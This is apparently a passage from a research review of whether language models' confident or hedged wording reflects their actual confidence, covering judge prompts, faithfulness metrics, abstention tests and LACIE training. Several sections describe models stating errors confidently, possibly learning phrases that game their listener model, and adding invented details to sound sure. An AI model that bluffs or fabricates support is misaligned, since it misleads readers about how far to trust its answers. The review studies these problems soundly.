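| about even | 0.506 | 0.507 |

The instructions also rank four pairs of hedges, for example putting "likely" above "probable", and all four rankings match the survey. Together, the instructions and examples cover 12 of the 17 phrases that Liu and colleagues list from the survey. A judge that had memorised the averages would have a correlation close to 1, so Gemini-2.0-Flash was not just repeating them. Still, a fairer test would use only hedges that do not appear in the prompt.

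One of these examples is wrong by the 2024 definition. Its sentence, about the film *Mata*, begins "There's little chance that anyone other than" and then names the Peruvian writer José María Arguedas. A reader who believed it would be almost certain that Arguedas directed the film, but the example scores it 0.129, the survey average for "little chance" by itself. The score seems to reflect the phrase alone, so a judge that follows this example could give a low score to a confident claim.

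The scores of other examples reflect something closer to forcefulness. A comment that mocks someone called Simpson for living in a "fact-free world" scores 0.779 because it is assertive, though a reader might not believe it. The question "Are you open to changing your view?" scores 0.011, though it makes no claim that could be true or false.

The 2024 and 2025 results may be compatible. Yona and colleagues averaged the scores for each hedge before comparing them with people's, which hides a lot of inconsistency. If a judge scored three answers containing "likely" at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average would still be 0.7, almost exactly the survey's 0.71. But averaging alone is unlikely to explain a Spearman correlation near zero, since the hedges range from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

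Negative hedges might explain some of the rest. Given a sentence saying that Carol Reed is highly unlikely to have directed a film, a judge might extract the claim that Reed did *not* direct it and score that 0.9, while the survey average for "highly unlikely" is 0.11. A few such reversals would greatly lower the correlation, even if the judge understood every sentence. Splitting the task into two prompts could reduce these errors or move them to the first step.

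Liu and colleagues ran a second test that doesn't depend on the survey. It used 800 texts of various lengths, which other researchers had collected and had people rate for assertiveness. The revised set-up again did best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.680 and a Spearman correlation of 0.663. This is better evidence that the judge can handle ordinary writing, because people rated whole texts rather than isolated phrases. But Liu and colleagues adapted some of their examples from a prompt by the researchers who collected the texts. If any of those examples were among the 800 texts, this test would have the same weakness as the first.

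### Rewording the request

A judge's scores can depend on how the researchers phrase their request, even when the examples stay the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items that people had already labelled. The judges had to decide whether a statement was accurate, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose the passage that better answered a query, or choose the better of two responses.

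For each item, the judge received the same request in two wordings. One pair asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by an instruction to answer yes or no. The simplest measure is how often the judge gives the same verdict both times. But judges sometimes change their verdict even when nothing in the prompt has changed, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each wording twice and calculated

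effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical prompts

Suppose a judge gives the same verdict on 96 of 100 items when it sees an identical prompt, and on 88 when the wording changes. The effect of rewording is −8 points. For a more erratic judge, the figures might be 80 and 78, an effect of only −2 points. That judge would look more stable only because its verdicts already varied more when the prompt stayed the same. The team therefore does not interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task.

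Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the team's threshold for practical importance. Agreement fell most on coherence ratings, by about three times as much as on the next most affected task. Of the 16 judges with usable results on every task, 14 lost the most agreement on coherence. Coherence remained the most affected task when the team reduced the five ratings to two categories, so the number of options can't fully explain the drop. Within a single family of models, larger ones were not reliably more stable.

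These results should be read with some caution. Models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, so the team grouped the judges by company in its main analysis, and two of its four claims didn't hold up. The team also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of the answers and made judges look less consistent than they were. Figures from that version shouldn't be used.

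Bellibatlu and colleagues did not test judgments of tone, but a decisiveness score is more like a coherence rating than a choice between two passages. To give either rating, the judge must place a text on a scale whose middle values have no obvious meaning. Scored examples might make such ratings more stable by showing what a 0.6 looks like, but they could also make the ratings depend on which examples the researchers chose.

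### Showing the judge the right answer

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how judges respond to extra material in the prompt. The team studied judges of tool-calling, in which a model carries out a task by choosing software functions and running them in the right order. Six judges rated five models' work on 3,808 tasks, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as whether the model had picked the right functions. The team compared these ratings with scores from a fixed program that had access to the correct sequence of calls.

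Each judge rated the work both with and without the correct sequence in its prompt. As the tasks got harder, the judges' agreement with the program fell 1.5 times as fast without the correct sequence as with it. On the hardest tasks, all six judges had 77% to 82% agreement without it, whatever their size. But seeing the correct sequence lowered the agreement of two of the strongest judges, by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues say the drop is consistent with over-anchoring, in which a judge relies too heavily on the correct sequence instead of judging independently.

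A scored example might have a similar effect on a judge of tone. If the only hedged answers in the prompt score between 0.5 and 0.8, the judge might score other hedged answers closer to that range. The comparison is loose, though, because the correct sequence belongs to the task the judge is rating, while a scored example comes from a different question and shows the judge how to use the scale.

Verma and colleagues also compared free-form instructions with a structured rubric, which sets out how to rate each criterion separately. For one combination of judge and model, the rubric raised agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 points, more than anything else they tried. Having the judge reason step by step before rating added at most 0.3 points. For a second combination, the rubric helped less overall and reduced agreement on hard tasks. A format that improves one judge may not improve another,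 which is also a reason to be careful about copying a decisiveness prompt from one model to another.

None of these experiments changed a judge's examples while keeping everything else the same. The prompts from Yona and colleagues and Ji and colleagues come close, since they contain the same four answers but treat the refusal differently. But their instructions also differ, and the two teams used different judges on different sets of answers. A proper test would change only the examples, keeping the judge, the instructions and the scored answers the same. It would also run each version twice, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the examples from the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

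Yona and colleagues included examples of good hedging in one of their prompts for the models whose tone they were measuring. Because models can be sensitive to the choice of examples, the team averaged the results over three random selections. Liu and colleagues did the same. But both teams gave the judge one fixed set of examples.

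## When confident wording says little about correctness

A listener can pick out right answers by their tone only if right answers sound more confident than wrong ones. Suppose a speaker gets a share *c* of its answers right, and a listener accepts a share *a1* of the right answers and a share *a0* of the wrong ones. The precision of the accepted answers is then

precision = *c*·*a1* / (*c*·*a1* + (1 − *c*)·*a0*)

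The numerator is the share of all answers that are right and accepted, and the denominator adds the share that are wrong and accepted. If the listener accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, *a1* and *a0* cancel, and precision equals *c*, the speaker's accuracy. A reader would do just as well by accepting answers at random.

The same formula can be written with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = *c* / (1 − *c*) × *a1* / *a0*

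The listener affects precision only through the ratio *a1*/*a0*, where *a1* is the share of right answers it accepts and *a0* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a speaker is right 55% of the time, raising precision to 0.9 takes a ratio of about 7.4. A listener could reach that by accepting 76% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones.

### What the listener added for untrained models

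Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.55, a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.56 for the untrained Mistral-7B.

| Answers | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 right | 418 | 132 | 76% |
| 450 wrong | 328 | 122 | 73% |

The counts were calculated from rounded figures, and because of rounding alone, the gap between 76% and 73% could be anywhere from zero to about six points. The lower counts given earlier, 620 accepted and 250 wrong, were mistaken. With 1,000 answers, the gap also has a standard error of about three points, so it could easily be chance. The AUROC of 0.54 is similarly weak, since guessing gives 0.5.

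The team tested five other untrained models with the same listener and reported each model's accuracy both over all questions and over only those it answered.

| Speaker | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | Precision of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B chat | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Llama3-8B chat | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
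| Llama3-70B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama3-70B chat | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Accuracy on answered questions is the fairer comparison, because a reply such as "I don't know" contains no answer to accept. By this measure, the listener was at most two points above the speaker, and for the base version of Llama3-70B it was eight points below. The chat models' AUROCs, from 0.59 to 0.63, suggest that the listener's scores are slightly more informative than its verdicts.

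The two accuracies for Mistral-7B are inconsistent. They imply that the model left about 7% of the questions unanswered, but the reported share is 0.8%. If 0.59 were the right figure, the listener would have accepted about 86% of the wrong answers and 76% of the right ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC above 0.5. The worked example therefore uses 0.55.

People did little better with the untrained Mistral-7B. Five participants judged 79 of its answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 31 of the 37 right answers (84%) and 32 of the 42 wrong ones (76%). Of the answers they accepted, 49% were right, compared with 47% of all 79 answers. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to contain about as many wrong answers as right ones, so it can't show how often people accept wrong answers in normal use.

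Precision also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If a listener accepts 76% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, and the speaker is right only 20% of the time, precision is 0.21. A confident tone is therefore least informative on hard questions, where readers are most likely to need help.

### Confident errors and unvoiced doubt

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest two causes of overconfidence. A model may lack information about whether its answer is right, or it may choose its words without regard to how a reader will interpret them. As a result, it may confidently give a wrong answer on every attempt, or give answers that vary between attempts but each sound certain.

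In a made-up example, a speaker gets 550 of 1,000 answers right. Its intrinsic confidence is high for 440 of the right answers and 135 of the wrong ones, and low for the rest. A listener accepts every answer that contains no hedge.

| How often the speaker hedges when its confidence is low | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 440 | 135 | 0.77 |
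| Half the time | 495 | 293 | 0.63 |
| Never | 550 | 450 | 0.55 |

Better hedging could remove up to 315 false accepts. The speaker is confident in the other 135 errors, so they would sound certain even if its tone matched its confidence perfectly. Reducing those would require the speaker to know more or to better estimate when its knowledge is unreliable.

Faithfulness, which is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, can detect unvoiced doubt and unnecessary hedging but not confident errors.

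### Why 0.5 is the usual baseline

A plain average of faithfulness scores can be misleading. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's intrinsic confidence in it. If that confidence averages 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on harder ones, its average faithfulness will also be 0.9 and 0.6, even though its tone is the same on both.

Yona and colleagues dealt with this by using a conditional score, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). They sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins, so each bin counts equally however many answers it contains. For a model that never hedges, the bin averages run from about 0.05 to 0.95, and their mean is 0.5.

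Yona and colleagues and later papers describe 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. This is true of a model that never hedges, but not of every model whose tone ignores its confidence. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness *d*, the definition implies

cMFG = 1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2

The table applies this formula, and a similar calculation for random wording, to some simple strategies, none of which uses the model's confidence.

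| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Every answer fully decisive | 0.50 |
| Every answer at random either fully decisive or fully doubtful | 0.50 |
| Every answer at a random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Every answer hedged with "probably" (0.69) | 0.71 |
| Every answer hedged to 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model can raise its cMFG score from 0.5 to 0.75 by hedging everything equally. Those hedges wouldn't help a listener tell right answers from wrong ones. A score near 0.5 from a model that never hedges shows that its wording doesn't reflect its doubts, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show that its wording does. To show that, researchers need to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

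### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on two sets of trivia-style questions with four prompts. Of the 40 scores, 38 were below 0.60. Under the plain prompt, none of the models hedged, even though no model's average intrinsic confidence was above about 0.8 on PopQA, the harder set.

The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA with a prompt that asked it to hedge when uncertain. Adding examples of good hedging to the prompt lowered that score to 0.53, though the same examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak relationship. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

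In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including maths, science and hallucination detection. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when they weren't asked to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple prompts for each dataset. More elaborate prompts, such as step-by-step instructions or promised rewards, improved on a basic request by at most 0.08 on average.

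Liu and colleagues also compared average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets and prompts. A model that hedged everything equally would fail this check. The correlation was significantly above zero for only two of the 16 models. Because the check compares averages, it can't show whether a model separates easy questions from hard ones within a dataset.

The team's own method, MetaFaith, uses a second model to write a system prompt, the instructions that come before a question. The prompt tells the answering model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. This raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no uncertainty prompt and up to 0.24 over a basic request, with little change in accuracy. Human raters preferred its answers to those from the basic request 83% of the time.

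It is less clear that the prompt made models hedge on the right answers. The highest score in the team's comparison of prompts was 0.75, for GPT-4o-mini on PopQA, and a model that hedged every answer to 0.5 would score the same. Prompts that gave examples of hedges but didn't mention self-awareness produced between about half and three quarters of the gain in the four models tested, so much of the improvement came from encouraging models to hedge.

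Some of the scores also suggest a problem with the bins. Even if a model's wording were as far from its confidence as possible, its decisiveness would be off by about 0.75 on average, giving a cMFG of roughly 0.25. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.00 on the hallucination dataset without an uncertainty prompt. Two techniques for matching confidence to accuracy produced scores between 0.10 and 0.29, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that such techniques harm faithfulness. Scores far below 0.25 probably mean that some bins contained no answers, so they aren't comparable with the baseline of 0.5.

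*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* uses a revised score, cMFG*, that covers only the range of confidence the model uses. It puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and weights each bin by its width, so that a crowded part of the range doesn't dominate. With this score, 0.5 may no longer be the right baseline. If a model's confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1, never hedging would score about 0.8.

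*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best current models at between 0.5 and 0.7 on the original cMFG and concludes that their wording follows their confidence only weakly. The table of simple strategies shows that a model can score 0.7 even when its wording has no relationship to its confidence.

### Does "probably" mean the same thing each time?

All these scores rely on a judge that interprets hedges as people do. But a model might use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.8. People would misread the word, but someone who had learned the model's usage could still get useful information from it.

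Gabrielle Liu, who also led the MetaFaith study, and Arman Cohan tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). They defined a marker's internal confidence as the model's average intrinsic confidence across the sentences where it uses that marker on a given dataset. For example, if a model writes "probably" in three sentences with intrinsic confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the marker's internal confidence is 0.7. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

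The experiments covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They used short answers, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum setting, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

The same word accompanied very different levels of confidence on different datasets. The table gives some figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. SimpleQA, like PopQA, is a set of hard factual questions, and SciQ contains school-level science questions.

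| Marker | PopQA | SimpleQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence was higher when it used "possibly" on a science question than when it used "probably" on a PopQA question. It used "probably" and "likely" almost interchangeably on all three datasets. A reader would learn more about the model's confidence from the type of question than from which of these words it used.

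Liu and Cohan also used each marker's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average when the new sentences came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12. The predictions were less accurate on a different dataset for all 13 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's smaller errors don't mean it used markers well. Its markers all had similar averages, with a standard deviation of only 8% of their mean, so they all gave similar predictions. Larger models tended to use markers more consistently, but their markers also differed less from one another.

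Liu and Cohan tested whether each model ranks its markers in the same order across datasets, even if the markers' values shift. The order seemed stable when they included unhedged sentences, with an average rank correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they left those sentences out, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13.

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Without |
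|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

One stable entry can make a ranking look much more consistent than it is. Suppose a model ranks four hedges and "no hedge". If "no hedge" always comes first and the hedges come in random order, the rank correlation still averages 0.5. Most of these models therefore distinguished hedging from not hedging fairly consistently, but were much less consistent about what each hedge meant.

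Individual answers can depart even further from a marker's usual meaning. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that a man called Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but its intrinsic confidence in that sentence was 1.0. GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae with an intrinsic confidence of 0.25, while its average for "often" was 0.89. The second example also shows a weakness in the method, because "often" describes frequency and need not express doubt. Liu and Cohan warn that single examples may not be representative.

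A version of the MetaFaith prompt made the markers' averages more alike in all four of the models it was tried on. For Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This fits the suspicion that such prompts make models hedge more without making the hedges more informative, but doesn't prove it.

### Doubts that don't affect the decision to answer

A model can also express doubt as a number and then answer as if it had no doubt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a choice between answering a question and abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned nothing. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points.

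If a model's confidence in its answer is *p* and a wrong answer loses λ points, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table shows four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns give the average points, scaled by the size of the penalty. In the first of these, the model decided whether to answer, and in the second, a program decided by applying the threshold to the model's stated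 confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Decisions consistent with stated confidence | Points, model decides | Points, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

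GPT-5-nano answered despite reporting a lot of doubt, so a simple rule based on its stated confidence removed nearly all of its losses. Qwen3-Next usually reported near-certainty, so its decisions to answer fit its stated confidence better, but that confidence was wrong, and the same rule still left it with large losses. Judged only by whether its decisions fit its stated confidence, Qwen3-Next would look more sensible than GPT-5-nano.

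Stated confidence was not very useful for choosing which questions to answer, either. None of the ten models scored above zero, the score for always abstaining, even when the program decided for them whether to answer. The rule helped mostly by making models answer less.

Wang and colleagues caution that a number a model writes down may not match its internal estimate, which could be closer to its decisions. Their test also measures whether a model answers, not how it words the answer. Still, their result weakens the inference, which goes back to Grice, that someone who states something flatly has good grounds for it. The models rarely withheld an answer even when a mistake carried a heavy penalty, so their willingness to answer is little evidence that they had good grounds.

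### When tone is useful

A model's tone helps a reader judge its answers only if the model hedges some of them, hedges more often when its confidence is low, and is less confident when it is wrong. The untrained models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested sounded about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so the listener could learn almost nothing about correctness from their tone.

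Whether a model hedges is usually a better guide to correctness than which hedge it chooses. Anyone who wants to use the differences between hedges should work out what each one means for that model on similar questions. GPT-5's "likely" went with a confidence of 0.81 on PopQA, but the word may mean something different in its legal or medical answers.

Sampling the model again can reveal uncertainty that its tone hides, but this takes more compute than reading the tone of one answer. It doesn't reveal errors the model makes confidently, because the model will keep giving the same wrong answer. Finding those errors requires an outside source, such as a reference work or a list of known answers.

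The most direct test of a listener is to compare how often it accepts right answers with how often it accepts wrong ones, on questions with known answers. The questions should resemble the ones it will be used on, and the test needs to be fairly large. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers and an acceptance rate of around 75%, a gap of less than about 17 points between the two rates could easily be chance.

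## Training a model on a listener's accept or reject decisions

LACIE is meant to make a speaker model's tone more informative. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues label each of the speaker's replies for whether the answer is right and whether the listener accepted it, then train the speaker on the combination.

### From ten replies to a preference pair

The training data comes from ten replies by the base Mistral-7B to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The team uses the two labels to sort these replies into four groups, ranked as follows.

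| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Best (tied) | Second |
| Answer is wrong | Worst | Best (tied) |

A wrong answer that the listener rejects counts as a full success, because the speaker's wording warned the listener not to trust it. Rejecting a right answer is a smaller failure than accepting a wrong one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call this ordering conservative and say it may not suit uses where helpfulness matters more than safety.

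Two replies to the same question form a training pair if their ranks differ. There are five kinds of pair, and the team cut each kind to the size of the smallest, 2,757, for a total of 13,785 pairs. They then trained the speaker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable and the other less probable. DPO learns directly from the pairs, so it doesn't need a separate model to turn preferences into reward scores.

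The team used the Mistral-7B replies in all their experiments, including those that trained Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The Llama models therefore learned when to hedge partly from another model's mistakes, and for Llama3-70B that model was also much smaller.

### What the label adds and what the listener adds

The contribution of each source shows up when the five kinds of pair are ranked by only one of them.

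| Preferred reply | Other reply | Ranked by correctness alone | Ranked by acceptance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, accepted | wrong, accepted | same | no preference |
| right, rejected | wrong, accepted | same | opposite |
| right, accepted | right, rejected | no preference | same |
| wrong, rejected | wrong, accepted | no preference | opposite |
| wrong, rejected | right, rejected | opposite | no preference |

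The listener adds the third and fourth kinds of pair. In these, both replies are right or both are wrong, so only the listener's decision separates them, and the speaker can learn from them how to phrase an answer. The correctness label still determines which phrasing is preferred, the confident one if the answers are right and the doubtful one if they are wrong. Ranking by acceptance alone would agree with LACIE's ranking on one kind of pair and reverse it on two, so a reward without a correctness label would encourage bluffing.

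In the last kind of pair, the listener rejects both replies and LACIE prefers the wrong answer to the right one, because its ordering is based on how well the tone suited the answer. But DPO trains on the whole reply, including the answer, so these 2,757 pairs push the speaker towards wrong answers. The first two kinds contain twice as many pairs and push the other way, so the overall effect should still favour right answers, though less strongly than training on correctness alone.

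The ordering also rewards only two levels of confidence. Suppose the best outcomes are worth 1 point, the worst is worth 0, and a rejected right answer is worth *b*, somewhere in between. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, then

value of sounding sure = *p*

value of sounding unsure = (1 − *p*) + *b*·*p*

Sounding sure is better when *p* is above 1/(2 − *b*), which ranges from 50% to 100% depending on *b*. The points table in the human study has the same ordering, and rescaling it gives a *b* of 0.25 and the 57% threshold calculated earlier. Above the threshold, the speaker gains nothing by making a 95% answer sound surer than a 65% one. DPO uses pairs rather than points, so this is only a rough guide to what the speaker learns.

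### Gains over untrained and correctness-only models

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions using the same listener and averaged the results over three training runs. Compared with the untrained base models, LACIE raised AUROC by 20.7 points and precision by 18 points on average, and cut calibration error by 7.8 points.

Some of that improvement is possible without a listener. The team also trained models on correctness alone, using pairs in which any right answer ranks above any wrong one. The table shows averages of their published figures for the base versions of Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

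| | Untrained | Correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Precision | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Recall | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Questions left unanswered | 9% | 10% | 31% |

Training on correctness alone produced about 12 points of the 18-point gain in precision by making the models right more often. Their precision was the same as their accuracy on the questions they answered, so the listener did no better than it would have by accepting answers at random. With LACIE, precision was 11 points above accuracy, which means the tone helped the listener tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding the listener also produced most of the improvement in AUROC and all of the improvement in calibration error. LACIE's AUROC was 13.3 points above that of correctness-only training,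 which did not reduce calibration error.

The models trained with LACIE also left far more questions unanswered, even though none of the training examples was an abstention. The paper's text gives their average abstention rate as 26.9%, but the figures in its table average about 31%. One possible reason for the abstentions is that "I don't know" is an extreme form of the doubtful wording that training favours for wrong answers.

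The trained models mostly abstained on questions they would have been more likely to get wrong. The table shows each base model's accuracy on the questions its trained version declined and on those it answered.

| Model | Accuracy where LACIE model abstains | Accuracy where LACIE model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 62% |
| Llama3-8B | 36% | 56% |
| Llama3-70B | 47% | 64% |

Abstaining still loses some correct answers, since the untrained Llama3-70B got nearly half of the declined questions right. Across the three base models, accuracy on all questions fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the change as "trading recall for precision" in their NeurIPS 2024 abstract.

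Abstention may also have raised AUROC. The team excluded abstentions from the calibration error but did not say whether they also excluded them from AUROC. If they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the listener could very easily have scored it low.

### Where correctness-only training nearly matched LACIE

On average, LACIE raised the chat models' AUROC by 12.7 points and precision by 8 points, and lowered their calibration error by 10.3 points, compared with the same models without LACIE training. But for the chat version of Llama3-8B, most of the improvement came from training on correctness alone.

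| Llama3-8B chat | Untrained | Correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Calibration error | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Questions left unanswered | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The only clear difference between the two trained models is in recall. The listener accepted 83% of the LACIE model's right answers and 56% of the other's. Their AUROCs are almost equal, so the two models probably separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The LACIE model probably sounds more confident overall, so more of its answers pass the listener's fixed cut-off. A lower cut-off would probably raise the other model's recall somewhat but reduce its precision.

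This is still a useful difference, because the correctness-only model hedged so much that the listener rejected nearly half of its correct answers. But the benefit is much smaller than the averages suggest. For the chat version of Llama3-70B, LACIE's precision was 0.79, only three points above the untrained model's. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also write that LACIE improved the accuracy of the Llama3 chat models, but their table shows slight drops or no change.

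### The same listener trained and tested the models

The Mistral-7B listener produced the accept and reject decisions for the training pairs and the scores used to calculate AUROC, calibration error and precision. The team also measured the listener's precision and recall at regular intervals during training and used the results to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

A speaker trained this way could do well by learning phrases that get high or low scores from Mistral-7B but mean little to people. The new test questions don't rule this out, because the same listener judged the answers. Testing the trained speakers with other listener models would help, but the strongest check is whether people respond to them as Mistral-7B does.

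### The human study

The team chose 100 TriviaQA test questions, 50 that the untrained Mistral-7B had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered incorrectly. They drew 20 questions from each of five ranges of the listener's scores. Each question came with one answer from the untrained model and one from the LACIE model, making 200 answers in all.

Five people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the answers. The team presented the task as a trivia game in which a teammate gave the answers. No one saw both answers to a question, and the team discarded work from anyone who failed one of the easy check questions mixed into each batch. After the team removed answers that participants already knew, 79 from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one remained.

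| | Untrained Mistral-7B | With LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.84 | 0.81 |

False accepts fell by 47%, from 32 to 17. Participants accepted 76% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 41% of the trained model's, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the speaker learned more than the listener's quirks. The drop is also hard to explain by stricter participants judging the trained model, since they would have rejected more right answers too.

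The listener was less accurate about the size of the effect. In the automatic test, it accepted 55% of the trained model's right answers, while people accepted 81%. It accepted roughly 20% of the wrong ones, counting abstentions as wrong, while people accepted 41%. The questions were not the same, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to have been more likely than the listener to accept hedged answers, whether right or wrong.

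The sample was small. A simple calculation gives a drop of 35 percentage points in the share of wrong answers accepted, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15 to 55. The team reports that this drop is significant at p < 0.05, although the threshold is given as "p < 0.5" in the caption of their results table, apparently a misprint. The rise in precision is less certain, because it compares 63 accepted answers with 47, and a rise that large would appear by chance about one time in eight. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, although only five people judged them.

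The team sampled evenly across the listener's scores, so the mix of tones in the study differed from what users would normally see. The 47% figure might be higher or lower in ordinary use.

The study also leaves out the correctness-only model, which gained precision in the automatic tests without a listener, so a human study with all three models would be needed to show how much of the benefit to people came from the listener's decisions.

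### Transfer to TruthfulQA

The team tested Mistral-7B, without further training, on 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Two fine-tuned judge models, not the listener, scored the answers, one for truthfulness and the other for informativeness.

| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Correctness only | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

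LACIE gained 16 points of truthfulness over correctness-only training but lost 7 points of informativeness. Some of the gain probably comes from abstaining, since an answer such as "I don't know" contains nothing false but usually scores zero for informativeness. Abstaining is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because even if every lost point of informativeness came from replacing a false answer with an abstention, 9 points of truthfulness would remain. Hedging false claims might explain some of the rest.

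### Details that nobody checks

The team also read 100 answers without knowing which model had written each one, and recorded the signs of confidence in each. The LACIE model hedged and abstained more than the untrained model and gave fewer short, bare answers. It also added more details, especially when it was right.

The training doesn't check whether those details are true, because the program checks only the extracted answer and the listener is told to ignore what it knows. A reply that pairs a right answer with an invented memory ends up in the best group if the memory makes it sound surer. The untrained model's answer about Diana Ross, which included two false number ones, would have been a preferred example if the listener had accepted it.

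*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this. Participants judged whether an AI's answer was correct, with or without supporting material such as the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The study measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong (one minus precision). Participants accepted more answers when they saw reasoning or explanations. False trust was very high when explanations only argued for the answer, and lowest when they gave points for and against.

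By that definition, LACIE cut false trust from 0.51 to 0.36 in its human study, so the added details did not cancel out the benefit of hedging. The details could still mislead a reader who wants to learn more than the answer.

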